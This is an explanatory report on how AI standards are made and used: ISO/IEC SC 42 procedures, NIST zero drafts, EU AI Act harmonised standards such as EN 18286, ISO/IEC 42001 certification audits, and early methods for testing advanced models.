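| 18 December 2023 | Publication | 40 |

Most of the time went on writing, commenting and rewriting. Two-thirds of it had passed before countries could vote on the enquiry draft, and another ten months passed before the final draft was ready. The last vote took eight weeks, which the new rules would shorten by only two. SC 42 holds two full meetings a year, and its working groups meet in person only then, so a dispute that the experts cannot settle by video call may wait months.

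Under the new rules, 42001 might have needed an extension, because its final draft appeared about four weeks after the 36-month mark. The limit could also affect slower projects such as 42102, a framework for describing what AI systems do and how. ISO/IEC registered 42102 in August 2023, and ISO still lists it at the enquiry stage. Progress can be slow even after a successful enquiry vote. The enquiry draft of 42006, a standard for the certifiers who audit companies against 42001, had passed by 17 October 2024, but the final vote did not open until 19 February 2025.

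Regional and national bodies sometimes adopt an international standard after it is published. European standards bodies have since adopted 42001 as a European standard, and the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), came out in May 2026, more than two years after the original.

### How a country decides its vote

Each country takes part through one national body, such as DIN in Germany or the British Standards Institution (BSI). These bodies run "mirror committees" of local experts who follow the international work. DIN has one that follows the SC 42 working group responsible for 42001. ISO expects the mirror committee to produce a single national vote that reflects all relevant interests. If the experts can't agree, or if nobody knows the subject well enough, ISO and IEC encourage the country to abstain.

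The public can comment too. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42001. Information Technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2022) opened the enquiry draft to British readers on 14 November 2022, and anyone with a free account could comment until 2 January. Reading a technical document and suggesting changes within those seven weeks, which included Christmas, was probably much easier for professionals who already knew the draft than for a charity or small company hearing of it for the first time.

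ISO and IEC include experts' time and travel in the total cost of a standard, but they do not pay for either. The experts' employers usually pay, with some help from public grants. National bodies pay for their own staff, and their membership fees cover most of the cost of the ISO and IEC offices in Geneva.

### The American arrangement

In the United States, private organisations write most standards. ANSI accredits these organisations and represents the country at ISO, but writes no standards itself. The federal government mainly uses the standards and contributes to their development. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use standards from these organisations unless doing so would conflict with the law or be impractical. A White House policy, Circular A-119, asks agencies to report their reasons when they write their own standards instead.

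The policy saves agencies from duplicating work and spares companies from following one set of rules for government customers and another for everybody else. But when the government urgently needs a standard, it can't order a private committee to start or finish one.

NIST coordinates federal work on AI standards. It develops measurement methods, and its staff sit on committees as experts. One staff member, Wo Chang, led SC 42's working group on data in 2022. This gives the government influence through good technical work, but ANSI, not NIST, casts the American vote in SC 42.

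### NIST's zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST began writing preliminary versions of standards, called "zero drafts", to give to standards bodies. Dunietz, who leads the project, explains in the presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that people involved in AI standards kept asking for standards on some topics as soon as possible and for advice from a much wider range of people. These aims conflict, since a larger committee usually takes longer to agree.

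NIST collects advice before the formal standards process begins. People can email comments in any form, including bullet points, and NIST (2025) invited organisations to hold listening sessions for their members. Contributing this way is much easier than joining a committee for three years. NIST turns the comments into as complete a text as it can and plans to submit it to a standards body, whose experts would start with a full draft instead of an outline.

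NIST began with the testing of AI systems and the documentation of models and datasets, and published outlines on both topics in 2025. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that the first full text, on documentation for the public, appeared in July 2026. NIST took comments until 16 September and said the next revision might be the last. The project had taken 16 months to produce one draft, which NIST still had to revise before handing it over.

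A NIST zero draft could save some time, but only a limited amount. ISO/IEC 42001 took about 13 months to become a committee draft. Even if a zero draft had replaced all of that work, the standard would still have taken 27 months, plus NIST's own drafting time. Experts from other countries may also want to rewrite an American text. But the wider consultation could be worthwhile even if the standard arrives no sooner, because objections are easier to deal with before a committee has negotiated every sentence.

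NIST's documentation draft may also overlap with existing work. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) asked for a vote on a standard for describing machine learning models, whose editor is Chinese. ISO lists that project as approved but at an early stage, so NIST's draft could advance it or compete with it, depending on which body receives the draft.

### IEEE and ETSI

At IEEE, a professional association for engineers, the members of a working group are individuals or companies, not countries. A separate balloting group votes on the draft. At least three-quarters of the balloting group must return a ballot, and three-quarters of those voting for or against must approve. IEEE 7001, a standard approved this way in 2021, covers the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, such as accident investigators. A designer can use these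 levels to specify how much an investigator should be able to learn from a robot's records, and an assessor can check whether the robot meets the specification. Interested engineers can start work on a standard without first persuading a national body, but the result lacks the national backing that an ISO vote provides.

ETSI, a European body that began in telecommunications, also lets companies and other organisations join directly. In January 2025 the British government published a code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI and offered it to ETSI as the basis for a standard. About three months later, ETSI published a technical specification based on the code, TS 104 223. It has since developed the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223, which needed approval from national standards bodies.

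This is encouraging for NIST, because ETSI started with a text that the British government had already put out for public consultation in 2024. But it is only one case, and cybersecurity specialists had years of experience with similar requirements for other software. There would be much less earlier work to draw on for a first standard for detecting deception in a model.

### China's national standards

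China also takes part in SC 42, where it has one vote and has led a working group, but the government controls its national standards. The Standardization Administration of China, part of the state market regulator, manages the system. Technical committees write the texts with experts from companies, universities and state institutes. Most national standards are recommendations, marked GB/T, and the mandatory ones are marked GB.

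China's GB 45438-2025, a mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content, is an example of how quickly a national standard can be written. It requires visible or audible labels for people and hidden labels in a file's metadata for software. The authorities published a draft for comment on 14 September 2024 and the final standard on 28 February 2025, and it took effect on 1 September 2025. Going from public draft to final text took five and a half months, compared with 13 months for ISO/IEC 42001, partly because a label format is a narrower subject than a system for managing an entire organisation. Chinese officials could also build on a practice guide on labelling that they had published in 2023.

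SC 42 and China differ mainly in who can end an argument. In SC 42, the chair must seek consensus among dozens of countries, and more than a quarter of the votes can block a text. In China, companies can comment on a draft and help write it, but state bodies decide when discussion ends. China's internet regulator wrote its own labelling rules alongside the standard, and both took effect on the same day.

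## European standards for the AI Act

In the European Union, private organisations write the technical standards that support many product laws, and the European Commission decides whether a standard gains legal effect. The EU has worked this way since 1985. A law sets out the "essential requirements" a product must meet, and a standard explains how to meet them.

The AI Act uses this method for high-risk AI systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps a bank decide who gets a loan. After a postponement, providers of these systems must meet the requirements from December 2027, or from August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October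 2026.

### From request to citation

The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, a formal decision that lists the standards it wants and what each must cover. CEN-CENELEC's *From Policy to Practice* (2026), a training course for committee staff, explains that the EU can't cite a standard without such a request. While the Commission is drafting the request, CEN and CENELEC convene a temporary group of members and experts to comment on it. CEN and CENELEC then accept or reject the final version. They can't make acceptance conditional on funding or a later deadline, so the drafting stage is their main chance to bargain.

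The Commission made its first request for AI standards in May 2023 and replaced it in June 2025 to reflect the final text of the Act. JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards. When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, and anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote. If the standard passes, every national body must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

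Companies can buy and follow the standard at this point, but it has no special legal effect yet. The Commission checks it against the request and the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Products that follow the standard then gain a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, so an authority that doubts a product has to show that it breaks the law. Standards remain voluntary, and a company can use another method if it can show that the method meets the legal requirements.

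The Commission can also reverse a citation. A member state or the European Parliament can make a formal objection if it thinks a cited standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements that a standard addresses. Each standard therefore has an annex, called Annex Z, that matches its clauses to articles of the Act and lists any relevant requirements it leaves out. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) adds that a clause doesn't cover a requirement merely by referring to another standard. If a standard and the Act define a term differently, the Act's definition applies. These rules stop a committee from using references to bring a document that the Commission has never assessed into EU law.

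The request expires on 28 February 2027. After that date, CEN and CENELEC will have no legal basis for offering further AI standards to the Commission unless it issues a new request. Doing so is "not a quick exercise", according to the training course. By October 2026 the Commission had cited only one standard.

### How much control the Commission has

In 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It argued that the European Commission was not ensuring that the standards process was open and accountable. In its reply on complaint 2025/1974/MIK, the Commission described its role before, during and after the drafting of standards.

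Before drafting, the Commission decides what to request and consults groups representing small companies, consumers, workers and environmental interests. During drafting, it monitors the work. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 at the time of the reply, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't vote or write the text. After drafting, the Commission assesses the standard and decides whether to cite it.

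The Commission told the Ombudsman that standardisation is a private activity and that it has no power to interfere in technical content, provided the committee follows the rules and the text matches the Act. It probably has more influence than this suggests, because experts who want their standard cited have good reason to listen to an official whose colleagues will later assess it. The Commission can't rewrite a weak clause, but it can refuse to cite the standard or adopt a common specification, a set of technical requirements that it writes itself when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. When it replied, it had no plans to adopt one but said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

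EU courts have made this oversight more important. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, partly because the Commission closely supervises how standards bodies produce them. In 2024, the Court ruled that the public interest in knowing the law justified releasing harmonised standards that had legal effects.

The Commission argues that the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. This is a reasonable reading, but citation comes too late for anyone who wants to change the text. A consumer group that objects to a clause needs to know about it while the committee is still drafting, or at the latest during the public enquiry. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness in this work (*Commission asked to enhance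 transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Outside consultants check the standards for many other product laws on the Commission's behalf. For the AI Act, the Commission decided to have its own staff do this, using the consultants' checklist as a guide. Under the checklist, a standard should agree with the law without reinterpreting it, leave no room for arbitrary choices and describe tests that other people can reproduce.

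The Act requires effective human oversight of hiring systems, which is harder to test reproducibly than a physical property. A laboratory can measure how hot a plug becomes and get nearly the same answer each time, but it is much harder to test whether a tired recruiter would notice a bad recommendation.

### The ten subjects

The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects. The table shows the main article of the Act for each subject and the document JTC 21 is preparing. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

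| Subject | Article | Standard or draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias |
| Record-keeping through logs | 12 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 | prEN 18229 series |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229 series |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | prEN 18229-2 |
| Robustness | 15(4) | prEN 18229-2 |
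| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286, cited in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 |

CEN-CENELEC released three of these drafts for comment in 2026: *prEN 18228*, *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282*. Technical documentation, the subject of Article 11, has no separate standard. The Commission told JTC 21 to cover it in the others, especially the one on quality management. The committee is also writing a guide to how the documents fit together, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, which will not give a presumption of conformity.

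The standards have to work for very different products, so they can't set one pass mark for all of them. Under the request, providers must instead choose suitable measures of accuracy, declare them and test them reliably. The request defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform its task, which is broader than the statistical meaning. If 1% of a bank's transactions are fraudulent, a system that labels every transaction honest is right 99% of the time but never catches a fraud. A provider would need to report a more useful measure, such as the share of frauds the system detects.

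The standards must also reflect the "state of the art", which the request defines as technical capability that people in the field accept as good practice. This doesn't have to include research that is still experimental. A new method for detecting deception in a language model would therefore probably have to be shown to work elsewhere before JTC 21 could require it. That is fair to companies, which shouldn't face a legal duty based on an unreliable test, but it means the standards lag behind what researchers know.

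### The February 2025 review

In February 2025, before the harmonised standards were finished, about a dozen Commission officials, some from its in-house research centre, reviewed every draft against the checklist. They found problems mainly with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards related to one another, and their structure and scope.

The Commission's reply gives no examples, but the request suggests why these problems matter. It calls for criteria that an assessor can check objectively. A clause that only requires "appropriate" data would fail, because two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a dataset was appropriate. The Commission also wants the standards to form one system. If the risk management standard refers providers to the accuracy standard for the choice of tests, and the accuracy standard requires them to choose tests according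 to risk, a provider could follow both and still not know what to test.

Reviewing the drafts early was sensible because years of work would have been wasted if the Commission had refused to cite a finished standard. The Commission acknowledged that problems often surfaced late when it relied on outside consultants for other laws. The review showed that the drafts still needed substantial work almost two years after the first request.

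### Who checks a high-risk system

A provider must carry out a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk system or puts it into use. The Act has two procedures of its own, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) calls internal and third-party assessment.

In an internal assessment, the provider checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation and confirms that the product meets the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. This is the normal procedure for AI used in hiring, education, credit scoring and most of the Act's other listed high-risk uses. Even if the provider ignores the harmonised standards, it doesn't need an outside check, but it must justify its own methods if an authority asks.

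In a third-party assessment, the provider applies to a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The notified body reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can examine the training data, and ask for further tests or run its own. If these steps are not enough, it can request access to the model, including its parameters, which is far more access than most independent researchers get. The notified body then issues a certificate and carries out periodic audits.

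Standards make the biggest difference for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces or try to infer their emotions. A provider that fully applies the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications can either assess the system itself or have a notified body assess it. If neither exists, or if the provider applies only part of them, the provider must use a notified body. When police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

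A biometrics company could not yet use this exemption, because only the quality management standard has been cited so far. Once the other standards are cited, a well-written standard will replace some of the checks an outside assessor would make, but a vague one will let companies approve sensitive products by their own interpretation.

AI that is part of another regulated product is assessed under that product's own law. For example, notified bodies already have to examine many medical devices, and they would check the AI in the same assessment.

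### EN 18286 on quality management

EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. This is the set of policies, procedures and records a company uses to make sure its products comply with the Act. JTC 21 sent the draft to public enquiry in October 2025, and the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. The Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* page records that the standard was adopted on 12 July and cited on 14 October, by Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The presumption of conformity began only with the citation, so a company that started using the standard in July had to wait three months for it.

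The enquiry draft of EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. ISO 9001, the best-known quality management standard, also counts customers' expectations. Under the draft, a hiring system that quickly removed most applicants by discriminating illegally would be of poor quality, even if employers were delighted with it.

Under the standard, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would start by identifying every legal requirement that applies to the product. It would define which of its AI systems the quality management system covers, then write a strategy for complying with the Act. For each essential requirement, the company could use a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard or its own technical solution, and it would have to document the choice.

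Senior managers would approve a quality policy and decide who was responsible for what. The company would provide enough resources and competent staff, and set procedures for design, data, testing and suppliers. After the sale, it would monitor the software's performance, control changes to it and report serious incidents to the authorities. If monitoring showed that the software had begun to reject older applicants unfairly, the company would have to correct the fault and deal with its cause.

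The draft lets a company build these procedures into an existing quality management system, so a medical device manufacturer would not need a second one. It also allows for the company's size. A firm with ten employees could have simpler procedures than a multinational, as long as those procedures gave people the protection the law requires.

The draft is weaker on consulting the people whom a system affects. Its guidance on consulting them about risks to their fundamental rights is in an annex marked "informative", which means that companies can comply with the standard without following it. The main text mentions consultation, tests in real conditions and reviews by independent experts only in a note, which says that a company's checks on whether its safeguards work "can include" them. An auditor would therefore struggle to fail a company just for consulting nobody outside it.

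A provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet the requirements of Article 17 that the standard covers. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) says the standard "changes everything", but this legal benefit, though useful, is narrower than that. The provider must still show that its product is accurate, secure and properly supervised, and for now no cited standards cover those subjects. A company could have excellent records and procedures and still sell a hiring system that makes poor decisions.

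### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

Many companies had hoped to use ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, to meet Article 17. The EU often bases its standards on international ones, and the request allows this if their definitions and objectives are consistent with the Act. The Commission found 42001 unsuitable because it defines "risk" differently from the Act and its management system has a different purpose.

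The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which in ISO's management standards usually means the effect on an organisation's objectives. This effect can be good or bad. Suppose a hiring system handles 100,000 applications a year and wrongly rejects 500 people because of gaps in employment caused by illness. Under the Act's definition, the harm to those 500 people is the risk, whether or not the company loses anything. A company that thought only about its own objectives might consider the risk small, because rejected applicants rarely find out why and employers would keep buying the software.

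This example is somewhat unfair to 42001, which also requires organisations to assess how their AI could affect individuals and society. A conscientious company using it would probably find the problem. But 42001 leaves organisations considerable freedom to set their own objectives and decide how much risk to accept. Under the Act, the law sets the limits, and a company can't accept a breach of somebody's rights to suit its business strategy.

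The two management systems also have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 helps any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI to manage it responsibly. A company can obtain a certificate for the way it uses a chatbot in its own offices. Article 17 is meant to make sure that providers' high-risk systems comply with the Act, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that they do.

The Commission's decision was therefore justified, although it means extra work for companies that have already adopted 42001. They can reuse some of their existing work, because the draft of EN 18286 includes a table matching its clauses to those of 42001. The European edition of 42001 also has "EN" in its name, but only EN 18286 gives companies a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

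### General-purpose models have a code instead

The ten subjects concern high-risk systems, which the Act defines largely by their use. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate obligations. For example, developers of the most capable models must test them and reduce serious risks to the public. The Act would give a presumption of conformity to a developer that followed a harmonised standard on these obligations, but no such standard exists. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested one as of October 2026.

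Until a harmonised standard is available, developers can rely on the EU's Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission has endorsed the code and describes it as a practical tool similar to harmonised standards. A developer that doesn't sign it, such as Meta, has to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

The code still has less legal force than a cited standard, because following it does not create a presumption of compliance that the Commission would have to rebut before finding that a developer had broken the Act. Signing does give developers some protection. The Commission would find it awkward to punish a company for following a document that it had endorsed, and the Act allows it to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

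There is a reasonable case for using a code at this stage. Harmonised standards should describe accepted good practice, and researchers still disagree about how to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities or deception. A standard written too early could give legal protection to companies that used poor tests. But the code lets developers choose more of their own methods, so outside auditors have fewer fixed criteria for judging them.

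The gap also affects companies that build high-risk products on someone else's model. A firm that makes hiring software with a general-purpose model can use EN 18286 to organise how it deals with suppliers. The Act obliges the model's developer to give the firm information about the model's capabilities and limits. But no harmonised standard yet specifies how the developer should test the model before providing that information, so the firm may have to repeat some of the tests.

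## Certifying that an organisation manages AI properly

Companies that want an outside certificate for how they manage AI usually seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Such certification is the most developed kind of AI audit, because the certifiers have a standard of their own to meet and an established system for checking them. The auditors examine how an organisation runs its AI work, and look at the AI itself only indirectly.

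### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as older standards for quality and information security. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources. The organisation then assesses its AI risks and chooses controls (measures that change a risk), such as requiring a named person to approve each new version of a model. In a separate impact assessment, it considers how the AI could affect individuals, groups and society. It must also audit itself, have its managers review the results, and correct the causes of any failures.

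Ami Mohandas, writing for Women in CyberSecurity, counts 38 controls under nine objectives in an annex to the standard. They include records of the data and computing a system uses and a way for people to report concerns, according to a comparison with Singapore's testing framework by AI Verify Foundation (2024). None of the specific controls is mandatory, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page. Each organisation writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it has included or left out.

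The organisation also decides which part of itself to certify, which can be a single department, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. The organisation must have criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but it sets those criteria itself. Two companies that sell hiring software could both hold certificates even if one tolerated twice as many wrongful rejections as the other. This freedom lets the same standard suit a hospital and a start-up.

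### Who checks the certifier

An accreditation body checks the certifier, and the certifier checks the company. For example, Anthropic received its certificate from Schellman, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited (Anthropic, 2025). A customer who relies on the certificate is trusting both the certifier and the accreditation body. Certifiers can operate without accreditation, so a buyer should check that the certificate names an accreditation body.

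UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, uses two standards to judge certifiers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of any management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI. Assessors also watch certifiers at work. During its pilot programme, UKAS observed audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. The first certifier it accredited for AI management systems was BSI, the national standards body.

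ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, six months after Anthropic announced its certificate, so the earliest certificates came before the final rules. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many of these rules. Auditors need a university-level education, four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. Team leaders need experience from three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, although three information security audits can count instead until the end of 2027.

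One year of AI experience is probably enough to follow a company's records, but unlikely to be enough to challenge a leading developer's researchers on whether their test for dangerous abilities was sound. The audit team can bring in technical experts to fill such gaps, but only as advisers, not as auditors.

The rules on independence are stricter. A certifier can't advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits. The people who did the audit can't decide whether to grant the certificate. But the company being audited still chooses and pays its certifier.

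ISO/IEC 42006 also has rules for calculating how long an audit should take, based mainly on how many people work on AI. The table gives some of the figures from *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide by the audit firm Sensiba.

| People working on AI | Auditor days if the company produces AI | Auditor days if it only uses AI | Auditor days if it has several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
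| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

An AI producer with 150 people would therefore get less than three times as much attention as one with five. Headcount is also a poor guide to danger, since a small team can build a very capable model. Certifiers also have to consider other factors. NSAI, an Irish certifier, looks at how complex the AI is and how sensitive its use is.

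### Auditing a hiring tool

Suppose a company has 60 people who design, train and sell software that ranks job applicants. Under Sensiba's table, its first audit would take about ten auditor days.

In stage 1, the auditors read documents such as the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments and the statement of applicability. They check whether the management system meets the standard on paper and whether the company is ready for a full audit. If the company wants to withhold its source code or applicants' data, the certifier must decide whether it can audit properly without them. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the company grants access.

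In stage 2, the auditors visit the company, though they can do some of the work remotely. They interview staff, watch them work and examine a sample of records. They might read the minutes of the meeting where managers set the limits for bias, the bias test results for a recent version, and the form an engineer signed to approve its release. They might also follow one rejected applicant's complaint to see what the company did about it.

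If the company's own rules require a bias test before each release, and two of the ten sampled releases had none, the auditors record a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. The company must find the cause and correct it. NABCB's checklist distinguishes major nonconformities from minor ones. The certifier must verify that the company has fixed a major one before granting the certificate, and must repeat stage 2 if it can't verify the fix within six months. For a minor one, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan for fixing it. The auditors can't recommend a particular solution, because they might later have to judge their own advice.

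The certificate lasts three years. It must identify the scope and the version of the statement of applicability, and make clear that the company can't label its products as certified. The auditors return each year for a check, which takes about a third as long as the original audit, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. For this company, that means about three days spent on complaints, changes, earlier nonconformities and a sample of other records. Before the certificate expires, the auditors review the whole system again. The certifier can suspend the certificate if the company seriously fails to meet the requirements or refuses a visit.

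A competent audit could miss serious discrimination. Suppose the company's procedure requires the tool to shortlist women at least 80% as often as men, and people over 50 at least 80% as often as younger people. Equal numbers of men and women apply, and a fifth of each group is over 50. The tool shortlists 20% of women over 50 and 30% of everyone else. It meets both requirements, because it shortlists women 93% as often as men and people over 50 83% as often as younger people, even though it shortlists women over 50 only two-thirds as often as everyone else.

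It therefore shortlists 28% of all women, which is 93% of the rate for men, and 25% of all people over 50, which is 83% of the rate for younger people. The tool passes both tests, but women over 50 are only two-thirds as likely as everyone else to be shortlisted. The auditors would see two properly completed and signed test reports. A good auditor might ask why nobody had tested sex and age together, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not require that test, and the auditors do not have to run the tool themselves.

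Auditors could also miss a fault that appears after their visit. If the company retrains the tool every month, a bad version could be in use for most of a year before they return, and their sample might not include it. A certified company must promptly report changes that could affect its management system, such as a new owner or a major change of process, but the listed examples don't include a new version of a model. AIQI Consortium acknowledges that no widely adopted standard fully deals with changes in a model's performance after retraining.

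### Which developers hold certificates

Several large AI developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, mostly for named products. Google Cloud lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Mastermind, a certifier accredited by the International Accreditation Service, issued Microsoft a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Microsoft also announced certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Microsoft Security Copilot. Salesforce lists Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI.

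Anthropic described its certificate as covering its "AI management system", which could mean the whole company. But its help page lists the certificate among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API, and refers readers elsewhere for consumer products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists security and privacy audits but not ISO/IEC 42001.

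Customers should read a certificate's scope before relying on it. A certificate that covers only named products offers no assurance about a model that the developer is still training or uses only internally. It also doesn't cover how customers set up the product. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* makes this point about Copilot, which can expose confidential files if a customer has given too many employees permission to read them.

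Microsoft's yearly audit in March 2026 found no nonconformities and suggested no improvements. That could mean the company manages Copilot very well or that the auditors were not very thorough. Microsoft makes the audit report available as well as the certificate, which gives customers a better chance of judging which explanation is right.

### Whether certification changes performance

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for there to be good evidence about its effects, but researchers have studied older management standards for decades. The main difficulty in these studies is that well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, so differences between certified and uncertified companies may have existed before certification rather than resulted from it.

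*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Those that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 were much less likely to go out of business than similar companies that did not. Sales, employment and pay also grew faster at the adopters that survived. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

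The results for ISO 14001, the environmental standard, are mixed. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities that were major air polluters. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others, even after accounting for past emissions and legal compliance. But *Environmental Management Systems and Company Performance* (Dahlström, Howes and colleagues, 2003), which used regulators' records of industrial sites in England and Wales, found that sites with certified systems had better procedures, training and record-keeping but no fewer incidents, complaints or permit breaches.

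A study of workplace safety is more encouraging. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel used certifiers' records and official American injury data to study OHSAS 18001, a safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Workplaces that sought certification were already safer than others, and after certification their injuries and illnesses fell by about a further 20% relative to similar workplaces.

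Certification can therefore improve outcomes, though not reliably. It probably works best when failures are easy to count. Factory managers know when a worker breaks an arm, but an employer may never learn that its AI hiring tool rejected a good applicant. The benefits for AI could well be smaller as a result.

Who pays the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited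 cut their pollution.

The auditors in Gujarat measured pollution under weak supervision, so the effect may be smaller for accredited AI certifiers. But AI companies choose and pay their certifiers much as the audited firms in Gujarat did. Accreditation bodies already do a mild form of rechecking by watching some audits. They could go further by sending a second team to repeat a few randomly chosen audits, without telling the certifier in advance which ones.

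### Paperwork and results

Critics of management standards have long complained that they reward paperwork. An old joke about ISO 9001 is that a company could be certified for making life jackets out of concrete, as long as it documented the procedure. Certifiers are careful about what they promise. On a 2026 certificate for Google's quality management, EY CertifyPoint warned that the certificate was "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation. Preparing for an audit also takes time, and a small company might make its product safer by spending that time on testing.

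Defenders reply that good results depend on organised work. If a rejected job applicant complains, the company needs to know which version of the hiring tool ranked her, what data it was trained on and who can withdraw it. Without records, the company might not even be able to confirm a fault. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires auditors to check whether the management system has achieved its objectives, so good documents alone should not be enough. However, the company sets those objectives, which makes this safeguard weaker than it seems.

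Organised processes are necessary, as the defenders argue, but the critics are right that they are not sufficient. A customer can reasonably treat an accredited certificate as evidence that a company is able to find and correct its mistakes, but should ask for separate evidence about the product. Certifiers could provide both, since ISO notes that a scheme for certifying AI products can include an audit of the management system. Under such a scheme, a hiring tool could have to pass tests of its rankings in addition to the audit. This would require agreed methods for testing the tool.

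## Standards for testing and auditing advanced models

It is harder to agree on a method for testing a large language model than for testing a hiring tool, because the hiring tool does one job and the model does thousands. Governments worry most about abilities that most customers never use, such as helping someone break into a company's network. US CAISI, UK AISI and their counterparts abroad have published a good deal of advice on testing such models since the start of 2026, but much of it is still in draft and most covers the simpler kinds of test.

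### What a testing standard must settle

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help an unskilled person break into a company's network. Two competent laboratories could test that claim and disagree only because they chose different tasks or because one tried harder to get good answers out of the model. A standard can prevent this by setting the tasks and the level of effort in advance.

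The first is the claim itself. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), advises testers to define exactly what they are measuring before they start, and to list what they are leaving out. "Skill at hacking" is too vague. Testers can measure "finding flaws in unfamiliar software without human help", but the developer's claim was about an unskilled person using the model, so they have to explain why the result is evidence about that claim.

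Test tasks should be varied, and neither too easy nor too hard to distinguish one model from another. Human scores on the same tasks also help in interpreting the results. For example, a model's score of 10% is alarming if experts score 12%, but unimpressive if students score 80%.

Testers then have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do, for example by rewording the instructions or letting it reason for longer. With too little effort, they may miss an ability that an attacker would quickly find. But if they keep adjusting the instructions to raise the score on a particular set of questions, they will overstate the ability. The network therefore recommends adjusting on one part of the questions, typically 70–80%, and reporting results only on the rest. With 250 questions, that might leave 50 for the final test. If the model solves 30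 of them, its score is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The split reduces overstatement but makes the score less precise, so it works best with a large set of questions.

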